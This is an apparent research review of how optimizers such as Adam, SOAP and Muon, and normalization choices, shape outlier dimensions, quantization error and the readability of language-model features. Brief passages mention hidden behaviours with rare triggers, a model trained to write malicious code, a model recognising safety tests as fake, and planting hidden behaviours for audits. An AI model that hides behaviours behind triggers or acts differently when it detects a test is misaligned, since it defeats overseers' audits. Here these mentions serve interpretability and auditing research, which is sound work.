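Suppose the first gradient of a weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Adam divides each entry by its own size, so every entry of its step is 1. SOAP first rotates the gradient into the basis of its eigenvectors, which lie at 45 degrees to the storage axes. The rotated gradient is diagonal, with entries 4 and 2. SOAP then applies Adam's rule, which turns both entries into 1, and rotates the result back, giving a step with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the residual stream would rotate the gradients and their eigenvectors, so SOAP's step would rotate too.

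He and colleagues tested SOAP in a pre-norm block with gated attention, as well as in the standard and Outlier Protected blocks. The table gives fuller results for their 125-million-parameter models. Kurtosis is again the kurtosis of root-mean-square values, and the last column gives perplexity after converting the weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
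|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard pre-norm | AdamW with larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.0 |
| Gated attention | AdamW with larger ε | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.5 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.6 |
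| Outlier Protected | AdamW with larger ε | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.9 |

SOAP gave the lowest perplexity with every block, so there is no sign that removing outliers made these models worse. But with gated attention, SOAP reduced kurtosis by less than half, and a larger ε reduced it just as much. Tokens are also more similar to each other under rotated optimizers, so SOAP may spread the dominant direction more than it removes it.

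Applying an optimizer's update rule in a learned basis often makes training more efficient per token. *Improving Adaptive Moment Optimization via Preconditioner Diagonalization* (2025) describes another optimizer that does this, using an Adam-like rule, and reports that it needs about half as much data as Adam to train LLaMA models.

The drawback is the resources each training step uses. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers on a cluster of Google's TPU chips. The memory figures are theoretical, and compilation is the time needed to prepare the training program.

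| Optimizer | Speed compared with Adam | Memory compared with Adam | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100% | 1 | 2.5 minutes |
| Muon | 98% | 0.7 | 4 minutes |
| Shampoo | 75% | 3.1 | 24 minutes |
| SOAP | Not measured | 2.8 | At least 3 hours |

These figures depend on the software and hardware, and a better implementation could improve them. On this system, Shampoo would need to take about a quarter fewer training steps than Adam to finish in the same time.

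### Muon

Muon also acts on a whole weight matrix, but keeps only one running average, the momentum matrix M. Any such matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are directions at right angles to one another, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each direction. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets all the singular values to 1. In the example above, the gradient's singular values are 4 and 2, and Muon's step again has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the first step, therefore, Muon and SOAP agree. SOAP later differs because it remembers earlier gradients in its averages.

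Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, it scales M down and then repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

Each repetition changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves U and V unchanged. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. The operation involves only multiplications by XXᵀ and X, so it meets Singh's condition for an optimizer that favours no coordinates.

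Muon is popular mainly because it makes training efficient, not because of its effect on outliers. *MuonBP* (2026) gives two reasons for using it in large training runs: it needs fewer tokens than Adam to reach the same loss, and it stays efficient with larger batches, so developers can use more chips at once. Its main disadvantage is that matrices are often split across chips, and Muon has to gather the parts before it can compute a step. Moonshot AI used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, a 2025 model with about a trillion parameters, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5, both for efficient training.

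Models trained with Muon may still have outlier dimensions. Muon is designed for the weight matrices inside the layers, and developers usually train the embeddings and normalization gains with Adam. Park and colleagues tested how much this matters.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues' recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, combines Muon with two changes to the architecture. Single-Scale RMSNorm computes

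γx/‖x‖,

where γ is a single learned number instead of one gain per coordinate. They kept this number because a fixed scale caused problems. Depending on its value, training either started very slowly or became unstable later.

The other change is an embedding projection, a learned square matrix between the embeddings and the first layer. A second projection sits before the output head. Park and colleagues trained the embeddings with Adam because Muon slowed training by a further 6%, and earlier work had found that Adam gives better results for embeddings. The projections keep Adam's axes in the embeddings from becoming the axes of the residual stream. After training, an engineer can multiply the projections into the neighbouring matrices, so the final model has a standard architecture.

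Park and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to test the components separately. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks. The 4-bit scores come from simple rounding of weights, activations and stored attention values.

| Layers | Embeddings | Gains | Projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Score | 4-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Per coordinate | No | 1,819 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
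| Muon | Adam | Per coordinate | No | 1,575 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon | Muon | Per coordinate | No | 361 | 11.7 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon | Adam | Per coordinate | Yes | 703 | 12.3 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 67 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Switching the layers from Adam to Muon barely reduced kurtosis when the embeddings still used Adam and each coordinate had its own gain, which was the setup closest to common practice. Using Muon for the embeddings as well reduced kurtosis further, but it stayed in the hundreds.

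The symmetry argument from the section on Adam explains why all three changes were needed. It predicts normal kurtosis only if nothing in the architecture or training process favours the stream's coordinates. Per-coordinate gains break the symmetry, and so do embeddings that Adam trains directly in those coordinates. A single gain and the projections remove both problems, and the measured excess kurtosis of 0.04 is very close to the predicted value of zero.

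Adam can produce outliers without per-coordinate gains, but such gains can be enough to keep outliers in place after the optimizer has changed. The OrthoAdam models with per-coordinate gains likewise still had outliers, even with softmax-1.

The ablation omits two informative combinations. If the symmetry argument is right, a model trained entirely with Muon and a single gain should have almost no outliers, even without the projections. Training with Adam, a single gain and the projections would show how much Muon itself contributes.

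### What remains after Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues then trained one model with the full recipe and one with Adam, each on a trillion tokens. Kurtosis stayed low throughout the run with the full recipe. They also found no massive activations, defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean. But attention sinks persisted, which is further evidence that models can have sinks without extreme values on single coordinates.

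The attention sinks worked differently in the two models. In the Adam model, queries and keys had very large values in a few coordinates, and most tokens received strongly negative attention scores. In the other model, the large values were spread over many coordinates, and the scores of sinks and ordinary tokens were more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both patterns of scores can direct attention to the first token.

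At least inside these attention heads, the recipe seems to have spread some large components across coordinates instead of removing them. It is unclear whether this also happened in the residual stream. A component of length 3,000 spread evenly over 2,048 coordinates would add about 66 to each. No coordinate would stand out, so excess kurtosis and the six-standard-deviation test would both miss the component. Park and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could check for such a component by measuring cosine similarity or looking for directions with unusually high variance.

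### The cost at a trillion tokens

Park and colleagues give the overhead of their recipe as 2% more training time per token, which doesn't account for any difference in what the finished models can do. Without quantization, the Adam model averaged 45.9 on the ten benchmarks and the outlier-free model averaged 44.4. The Adam model did better on nine of the ten, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), where it scored 14.5 against 10.5.

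The scores had been nearly equal after 100 billion tokens, so the gap may grow with longer training. But each recipe had only one long run, so the gap could also be due to chance, and each optimizer used a single learning rate, so better tuning might close it. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that the recipe's penalty is only 2%.

With 4-bit rounding, the outlier-free model did much better, scoring 35.7 against 26.5. But developers can get much of this benefit without changing how they train. The table shows perplexity after 4-bit quantization. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights to reduce the error in each layer's output, and here it also includes a rotation inside the feed-forward networks. SpinQuant is similar to QuaRot but learns its rotations.

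| Method | Adam model | Outlier-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| GPTQ | 3,723 | 14.3 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

For a developer who already uses QuaRot or SpinQuant, removing outliers in training would therefore improve perplexity by a few points at most, and the developer would have to weigh this against the lower scores at full precision. The recipe is also untested above 1.4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

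### Penalizing large activations

Developers can also keep Adam and add a penalty for large activations to the training loss, as Liang and colleagues did in *TWEO*. This avoids the drawbacks of a new optimizer, but many such penalties depend on the choice of coordinate axes. For example, if the penalty is the sum of fourth powers, a vector with one value of 30 and zeros elsewhere has a penalty of 810,000, while a vector of the same length spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates has a penalty of 810. A model could therefore eliminate almost all of the penalty without shrinking its activations along the dominant direction.

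Penalties that don't change under rotation would avoid this loophole. One option is to penalize the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which limits how much the matrix can amplify any direction, whether or not it lies on an axis. But a model may need a large shared component, for example to shrink the other features before they enter a layer, and a penalty that removed this component could hurt performance more than one that only spread it across dimensions.

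### Outlier measures can fail to predict quantization error

Most of these recipes use kurtosis to measure success, on the assumption that models with lower kurtosis are easier to quantize. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with six optimizers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The optimizers were AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD (which also learns how to rescale gradients) and Scion (a relative of Muon).

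For each model size, the researchers chose a loss that every optimizer could reach and took a checkpoint from each run at that loss, so the checkpoints were about equally good before quantization. They then rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits and measured average accuracy on three benchmarks. The full-precision column shows each optimizer's best model, not the checkpoint matched by loss.

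| Optimizer | Full precision, 760 million | 4-bit, 760 million | 4-bit, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 63.9 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Muon | 64.6 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| PSGD | 61.5 | 52.1 | Not tested |
| Scion | 63.8 | 53.7 | Not tested |
| Shampoo | 63.1 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| SOAP | 62.3 | 46.2 | Not tested |

Muon had the lowest max-to-median ratio of the six optimizers but lost a great deal of accuracy when quantized. Shampoo had the highest ratio and generally lost the least accuracy. Across the 760-million-parameter models, neither this ratio nor kurtosis correlated with accuracy after quantization.

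Vlassis and colleagues explain this by following the error through the network. If R is the squared relative error after a module, they show that

R = A + B + C,

where A is the error inherited from earlier modules, B is the new error from quantizing this one, and C is the interaction between the two. Outliers mainly affect B, but A made up nearly all of the total. What matters most is therefore how much each module amplifies existing errors.

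A layer can increase R without any outliers. If it doubles the coordinate that carries the error and halves the one that carries the useful signal, the error becomes four times as large relative to the signal, and R grows sixteenfold. Muon's linear layers amplified errors the most, and those of AdamW and Shampoo the least.

Vlassis and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of He and colleagues, who found that kurtosis closely tracked 8-bit error, and those of Park and colleagues, whose outlier-free model degraded far less at 4 bits than their Adam model. This is probably because the studies cover different ranges of kurtosis. Vlassis and colleagues used an architecture that normalizes queries, keys and the output of each component, which all tend to suppress outliers. Their AdamW models worked reasonably well in 4 bits, whereas Park and colleagues' Adam model fell almost to chance.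 Extreme outliers can ruin a quantized model, but once they are gone, the remaining differences in kurtosis may matter less than how errors build up.

The earlier tables also include cases where kurtosis fell but the quantized model performed worse. In Park and colleagues' ablation, using Muon for the embeddings cut excess kurtosis from 1,575 to 361 but lowered the 4-bit score from 29.0 to 26.3. In He and colleagues' standard models, a larger ε reduced kurtosis but raised 8-bit perplexity from 59 to 216, although both perplexities varied widely with the data used to set the quantization range.

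Training with simulated 4-bit arithmetic from the start made the choice of optimizer matter much less. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained this way reached an accuracy of 67.1 with Muon, 66.8 with AdamW and 67.3 with Shampoo.

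## Whether the choice of optimizer changes how readable features are

The recipes in the previous section were evaluated on kurtosis and accuracy after quantization, which don't measure whether a model's features are easier to find or understand. There are still reasons to expect the optimizer to matter. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), a position paper, argues that the optimizer influences what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast, so developers could use it to build in properties they want. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that models pretrained with different optimizers differ in their weights and activations, and that a model forgets less when developers fine-tune it with the same optimizer they used for pretraining.

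The obvious test is to train language models that differ only in their optimizer, train a sparse autoencoder on each, and compare the features. No one seems to have published such a study, or one that compares neuron ratings or circuits across optimizers in language models of realistic size. The closest studies use linear probes.

### Probes on models trained with Muon and Adam

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared optimizers using the same architectures, data, training budgets and hyperparameter searches. They trained image classifiers with 11 and 22 million parameters using Muon, Adam and SGD. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 and 354 million parameters using only Muon and Adam, because SGD trains such models poorly. They fitted a linear probe to each layer and measured its margin, which is the gap between the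 correct class's score and the other classes' scores. Muon gave larger margins at nearly every layer. Models trained with Muon were also more robust to corrupted images and text.

The main weakness is that the models had equal training budgets but not equal losses. Muon usually lowers loss faster, and a model with lower loss may be easier to probe regardless of optimizer. Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon also gives a larger margin at equal loss, but only for a simplified one-layer classifier.

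A probe also can't show that the model uses the information it finds. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, studied small transformers that had learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. Muon trained the hidden matrices, while AdamW trained the embeddings and the output head. In five runs, a single update cut test accuracy to between 1% and 66%. New linear decoders, fitted to the activations of failed models from the same runs, still gave the right answer on at least 98% of test examples, so probes alone would have missed the failure. The features had survived, and putting the previous output head back restored accuracy to at least 91%.

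Studies of other small networks don't show a consistent effect:

- Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, an undergraduate thesis, measured how strongly hidden neurons preferred one handwritten digit. It used four optimizers and found that larger learning rates and smaller batches could make neurons more selective, so a fair comparison has to control for both.
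- *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found similar biases towards easy features with every optimizer it tried. The optimizers diverged only with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.
- *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) compared pictures of the internal representations that Adam and Muon produced in networks trained to reproduce a single image. It links better-organized representations to more accurate reproduction, which is again a difference in how well the network learned its task.

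### Probes on models with different weight decay

The evidence on weight decay is better controlled. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained five groups of language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only weight decay within each group. They then trained probes on the last token's vector to predict whether a film review was positive and what topic a news article covered. In all five groups, more weight decay generally made the probes more accurate at every layer.

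A lower loss can't explain why higher weight decay made probing easier. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.3 increased the loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706. For models trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, the loss was lowest at values between 0.5 and 1.0, so raising weight decay into that range made probing easier without increasing the loss.

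The reason the probes improved is less clear. McClendon and colleagues found that massive activations shrink as weight decay increases. If outlier dimensions shrink too, it may be easier to train probes that use the smaller coordinates with ordinary methods. Standardizing every coordinate before training the probes would test this. It would also help check the comparison of Muon and Adam, since Adam tends to produce larger outliers.

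Han and colleagues also found that a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the product of the query and key matrices. Rank counts the independent directions a matrix uses, so an inspector would have fewer directions to examine when working out what an attention head compares. None of these results measures whether single coordinates are readable, though, since rotating the activations would change the coordinates but leave the best linear probe exactly as accurate.

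### How Muon treats common and rare facts

Muon's effect on how models store facts is easier to explain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, treat a weight matrix as a memory that links subjects to objects. If fact i links the subject vector sᵢ to the object vector oᵢ, the matrix stores

W = Σ oᵢsᵢᵀ.

When the subject vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by a subject vector returns the matching object.

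Suppose 99% of the training examples concern one fact and 1% concern another. In a simplified version of the first training step, the gradient points towards 0.99 o₁s₁ᵀ + 0.01 o₂s₂ᵀ. The table shows how far each optimizer moves the matrix towards each fact, in multiples of the learning rate.

| Optimizer | Common fact, vectors on the axes | Rare fact, vectors on the axes | Common fact, vectors at 45 degrees | Rare fact, vectors at 45 degrees |
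|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Adam | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the vectors lie along the axes, each fact has its own entry in the matrix, and Adam gives both entries the same step. When the vectors are at 45 degrees to the axes, the four entries of the gradient are about 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.50. Adam turns them all into 1, which erases the small differences that encoded the rare fact. Muon sets both singular values to 1 in both cases.

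Wang and colleagues prove a more general version for a one-layer model. Muon learns all the facts at similar rates whatever their vectors, but with some vectors Adam can learn certain facts much worse than others. In experiments on a knowledge task, both optimizers did well on common classes, but Muon did better on rare ones. Muon's weight matrices also had more even singular values. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) reports that Muon also keeps the smaller singular values larger than AdamW does in models whose weight matrices are built from smaller blocks.

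Ruan and colleagues found the same tendency in activations. Activations from models trained with Muon had a higher effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations really use. The effective rank is 4 when four directions are equally strong, but close to 1 when one is strong and the other three are very weak. The few strongest directions also held a smaller share of the total. The outlier problem may partly explain these results, since removing one very large coordinate would make the activations look far more evenly spread even if all the others stayed the same.

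Some of Muon's advantage on rare facts could also come from faster learning, because a model that has learned more overall will know more rare facts. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a 160-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 steps. In *AdamW or Muon?*, Lingle tuned the learning rate for both optimizers at 4.7 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens, and found a much smaller gap, with best losses of 2.237 for Muon and 2.243 for AdamW. The gap of 0.35 in Wang and colleagues' comparison may therefore reflect short training or imperfect tuning.

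### Clearer rare features or a longer catalogue

If Muon does represent rare facts more strongly, even at equal loss, this could help an inspector. Sparse autoencoders are trained on squared error, and learning a feature that is both rare and weak reduces that error only slightly. If Muon makes the feature twice as strong when it is present, leaving it out adds four times as much error, so a dictionary of the same size is more likely to include it. Rare features matter for safety because a hidden behaviour may depend on a trigger that hardly ever occurs.

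However, a model that uses more directions takes longer to catalogue. An autoencoder with a fixed number of features would have to leave out more of those directions or merge several into one feature. Rare features also take a lot of text to interpret, because a feature that is active on one token in a million appears only about 100 times in 100 million tokens.

Tools that rely on a few dominant directions could also work less well when a weight matrix's singular values are close to equal. Pearce and colleagues could describe many features of bilinear layers with two eigenvectors each because the other eigenvalues were small. Muon might make these eigenvalues more equal, but near-equal singular values in the weights don't guarantee that, and nobody appears to have checked.

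A model trained with Muon may also rely on more features at once. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained classifiers on images that could be identified either by the digit they showed or by an added pixel pattern. The model trained with SGD relied only on the digit for much of its training, while the model trained with Muon ended up depending more on the pixel pattern. In theory, gradient descent learns the strongest component first, while a simplified version of Muon learns all components together. Someone auditing the Muon model would therefore need to find the shortcut as well as the intended feature.

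No experiment has measured either effect, but I expect the first to matter more to an inspector looking for a particular rare behaviour, and the second to matter more to one who wants a complete account of the model.

### When theory predicts one factor per neuron

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training should give each neuron a single meaning. They assume that hidden factors generate the data and that a network learns to predict labels from a scrambled version of these factors. If the network has at least as many neurons as there are relevant factors, the best solution represents those factors linearly, but each neuron can still hold a mixture of them.

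Under stronger assumptions, neurons no longer mix factors. The factors must be non-negative and follow a particular kind of exponential distribution, and the network must have exactly as many neurons as factors and non-negative activations, as with ReLU. Then, among the lowest-loss solutions with a fixed total variance, the one with the smallest average squared activation has exactly one factor in each neuron.

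In a ReLU layer, a pressure towards small activations favours neurons that each hold a single factor. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A neuron that holds z₁ has variance 1 and an average square of 2. A neuron that holds (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its average square is 3 because adding two positive factors raises its mean. The difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would have an average square of only 1, but it is negative half the time, and ReLU outputs can't be negative.

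Zhou and Klindt confirmed this on synthetic data with ten random seeds. Networks with a ReLU output gradually came to represent one factor per neuron, while networks with a linear output recovered the same information but kept the factors mixed. Weight decay substantially sped up the alignment, which fits the theory because smaller weights tend to produce smaller activations.

The result shows that an ordinary training setting can favour readable neurons, but most of its assumptions fail in a language model. The most serious problem is that a language model probably has far more features than neurons. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a network has too few neurons, the best solution generally isn't even linear in the factors. Their theory also shows that a sparse dictionary can recover the factors, even when no neuron matches one, if the factors are sparse and the labels depend only on a suitable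 compressed version of them. Using a sparse dictionary is also closer to how people already inspect language models.

Han and colleagues' probes show that information became easier to read from whole vectors, and the synthetic experiment shows that information moved onto single neurons when the network had enough of them. Even together, these results don't establish that weight decay makes neurons in language models more readable.

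### Special directions defined by content

A direction can also be special because of how the model uses it, regardless of how it relates to the axes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for directions that represent words a model is ready to say, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual vector h at one layer would change the final residual vector, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J. Ignoring the final normalization, multiplying Jh by the output head W gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of WJ is therefore a direction that corresponds to one token.

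These directions don't depend on the coordinates. Rotating the stream by R turns h into Rh, J into RJRᵀ and W into WRᵀ, so the scores become

WRᵀ · RJRᵀ · Rh = WJh.

An inspector would read exactly the same words from the rotated model. By contrast, its outlier dimensions would no longer stand out.

The researchers tested whether these directions matter by asking the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. They swapped one concept for another using only one of the two parts, scaled to the same size. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions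 in later layers, its success rate fell to zero.

A direction's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Outlier dimensions can hold most of a vector's squared length but contain little information about the text, whereas these directions controlled what the model reported despite never holding more than 10% of the variance in a layer. These directions have also been useful in audits. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", and in some safety tests it showed that the model represented the situation as fake.

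The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It may also work less well on small models. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, although a check of the code against the original method found almost no numerical error. The Anthropic researchers found that larger Claude models were usually better at holding a concept in these directions when told to, so GPT-2 may lack much of this structure.

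Guda, in *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, asks what researchers should require of a structure before they call it privileged. The lens directions don't form a privileged basis in the usual sense, because there are more of them than coordinates and the architecture doesn't single them out. Calling both the coordinates and the lens directions "privileged" makes it easy to assume that removing one kind of privilege affects the other. An optimizer that favours no coordinates could still produce a model with privileged lens directions, and nobody seems to have compared these directions across optimizers.

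### Should training favour coordinates or not?

Some researchers want training to favour particular coordinates, so that an inspector can read single units, while others want it to favour none, so that artefacts don't affect probes, similarity measures and sparse autoencoders.

There is some evidence that concepts have their own coordinates where the activation function creates the axes. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in the neurons than in the feed-forward networks' mixed outputs, and Zhou and Klindt show that neurons can each have a single meaning under the right conditions. There is much less evidence for this where the optimizer creates the axes. In the residual stream, Adam's bias toward certain coordinates has mainly produced outlier dimensions, and no one has shown that it gives ordinary concepts their own coordinates.

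Adam doesn't always align neurons with individual inputs either. In a classification problem with two input coordinates, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that gradient descent turns every neuron towards the first axis, while Adam without momentum turns some towards the diagonals. Those neurons mix the two coordinates, and under some conditions the mixing lowers the test error. Developers who want monosemantic (single-meaning) neurons may therefore have to give up some performance, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, calls the question unsettled. It cites one study in which less monosemantic models performed better and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

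Outliers distort linear tools, but an optimizer without preferred axes may leave much of that distortion in place, only spreading a large shared component over many coordinates. Subtracting the average vector works with any optimizer and requires no change to training.

The two hopes are compatible if developers pursue them in different parts of the model. Removing favoured coordinates from the residual stream would lose little, because the best tools there read directions anyway. Neurons would keep their special axes under any optimizer. It is unclear whether Adam's separate scaling of each parameter also helps neurons specialize. If it does, switching the feed-forward matrices to Muon could make neurons harder to read.

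### An experiment that would answer the question

A good experiment would compare at least AdamW, Muon and OrthoAdam. Unlike AdamW, Muon has no preferred axes, and it also learns strong and weak directions more evenly, so comparing only these two couldn't separate the effects. OrthoAdam changes only the axes, so if its features resemble AdamW's and only Muon's differ, the axes are probably not the cause. All the models would need a single normalization gain and Park and colleagues' embedding projections, so that the architecture doesn't reintroduce preferred axes.

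Researchers testing whether the optimizer changes how readable features are should compare checkpoints with equal loss, as Vlassis and colleagues did for quantization. Lingle's results suggest that this is practical even for models with billions of parameters. Researchers would also need several seeds per optimizer, because two models trained with Adam can differ a lot even when they start as the same function, as Singh's pairs did.

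Each model should get its own sparse autoencoders, with the same dictionary size, number of active features and amount of training text. Even then, the scale of the activations could bias the result. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, point out that scaling up one direction 100 times makes errors along it count 10,000 times as much. Undoing such scaling raised the recovery of known features from 0.506 to 0.913 in one synthetic test, but lowered it from 0.836 to 0.482 in another where the features had a different geometry. The comparison should therefore use both raw and rescaled activations. The autoencoders are usually trained with Adam too, and Adam favors certain axes. Randomly rotating every model's activations first would stop this from helping one model more than another.

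Reconstruction error isn't enough to judge the features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) trained one kind of autoencoder with both SGD and Adam, and at one learning rate Adam reached nearly 50% lower loss without finding better features. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) is a better guide to what to measure. It tested a training method that encourages nearby neurons to work together, and measured neuron selectivity, sparse autoencoder features and the effects of patching activations separately. Circuits became more concentrated but neurons did not become more monosemantic, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

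The researchers could also plant the same hidden behaviour in every model and see whether inspectors find it. They would have to plant it in several ways, because *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of such test models depends strongly on how researchers train them.

An easier first step would be modular addition, where researchers already know that trained networks use a circuit based on waves of different frequencies. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on this task with at least five seeds per setting. Even when the circuit is known, a common test can give misleading results. It keeps only the wave components that match the task and checks whether the model still gets the right answers. Janati and colleagues show that this amounts to averaging the model's output over all pairs of numbers with the same answer. A lookup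 table that contains only the training examples would also pass, as long as each answer appears at least once in training. A stronger test would be to predict how changing a proposed feature will change the model's answer, then check the prediction.

If the full experiment found that Muon makes features clearer but neurons harder to read, developers could keep Adam for the feed-forward networks and use Muon for the value and output matrices in attention. In Wang and colleagues' 160-million-parameter models, that combination gave only about half of Muon's improvement in loss over Adam.

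## Training for small, readable circuits, and its price

Developers choose optimizers and normalization layers mainly for speed and stability, so any effect on readability is a by-product. Some researchers have instead trained models to be readable. The main example is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which describes language models in which almost every weight is zero.

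### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) model, every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections. Spreading a concept over many coordinates would use up these scarce connections, because every neuron that uses the concept needs a connection to each of those coordinates.

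Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual coordinates, and all of them learned from Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW updates all the weights, including those currently at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

The program keeps every weight at first, then lowers the share of nonzero weights to its target over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if an update makes it large enough. The program keeps at least four nonzero weights per neuron so that fewer neurons go permanently silent. At several points in each layer, it sets all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero.

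Sparse weights give the residual stream a privileged basis by design. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees would turn a neuron's input weights of (1, 0) into about (0.71, 0.71), which needs two connections instead of one. This constraint encourages the model to give ordinary concepts their own coordinates, whereas Adam's bias toward the axes does not. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as weights became sparser, and took this as a sign of sparser features. Outliers could also raise kurtosis, so examining what particular coordinates do provides better evidence.

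### Extracting a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single coordinates of an attention head's queries, keys or values, and single reads from or writes to a residual coordinate. The edges are the nonzero weights between them.

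The search gives every node a number τ, and keeps the node if τ is positive. It replaces the activation of every other node with that node's average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the τ values to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Keeping or dropping a node is a sudden switch with no useful gradient, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. Finally, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which means that the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. Their measure of readability is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks.

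To test whether a circuit was faithful, they ablated everything else and checked that the circuit could still do the task. They also ablated only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

### Two circuits in detail

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, the first feed-forward network computes one number that is positive for either kind of mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. The head's query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the current token.

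Suppose the head's attention score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for nine other tokens. Softmax then gives the mark a weight of exp(5)/(exp(5) + 9), which is about 0.94. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention coordinates have 41 edges in the entire model, so an inspector could realistically check all of them. Gao and colleagues also tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value on all training text raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

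A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. For example, with 10 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 tells nested lists from flat ones. With 100 tokens, two open brackets give an average of only 0.02, which is below the threshold.

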